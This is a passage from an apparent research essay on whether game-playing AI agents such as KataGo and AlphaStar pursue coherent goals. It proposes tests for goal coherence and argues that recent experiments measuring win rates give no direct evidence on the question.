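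The Core War experiments partly fit this argument, since warriors from later rounds did better against unfamiliar opponents. But a broad collection of habits could produce the same improvement without any goal.

An agent can fail badly and still have a coherent goal. KataGo's developers built the goal of winning into its search, and its losses to weak adversaries point to mistaken evaluations of positions rather than a confused ranking of outcomes. AlphaStar's training rewarded it for following human build orders as well as for winning, so even a program that had learned to pursue those rewards perfectly would not have aimed only to win.

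A direct test would need situations in which winning conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. If a program has trained on games in which the winner nearly always captures more pieces, researchers could give it positions it can win only by sacrificing pieces, and check separately that it can tell which moves win. If it can but captures pieces anyway, its choices don't track winning. Researchers could also block its usual route to a win and see whether it finds another, and let it choose between many pairs of final outcomes to look for cycles in its preferences. The example of the bird's three foods shows why the outcomes have to be final. To test whether changing opponents made the difference, researchers would have to train an identical network against fixed opponents and compare the two.

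The 2025 and 2026 experiments on Go, board games, Core War and coding measured win rates, exploitability and correct solutions. An agent could do well on any of these measures with one coherent goal, several competing goals, or none. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence on whether training against changing opponents makes an agent's goals more or less coherent.
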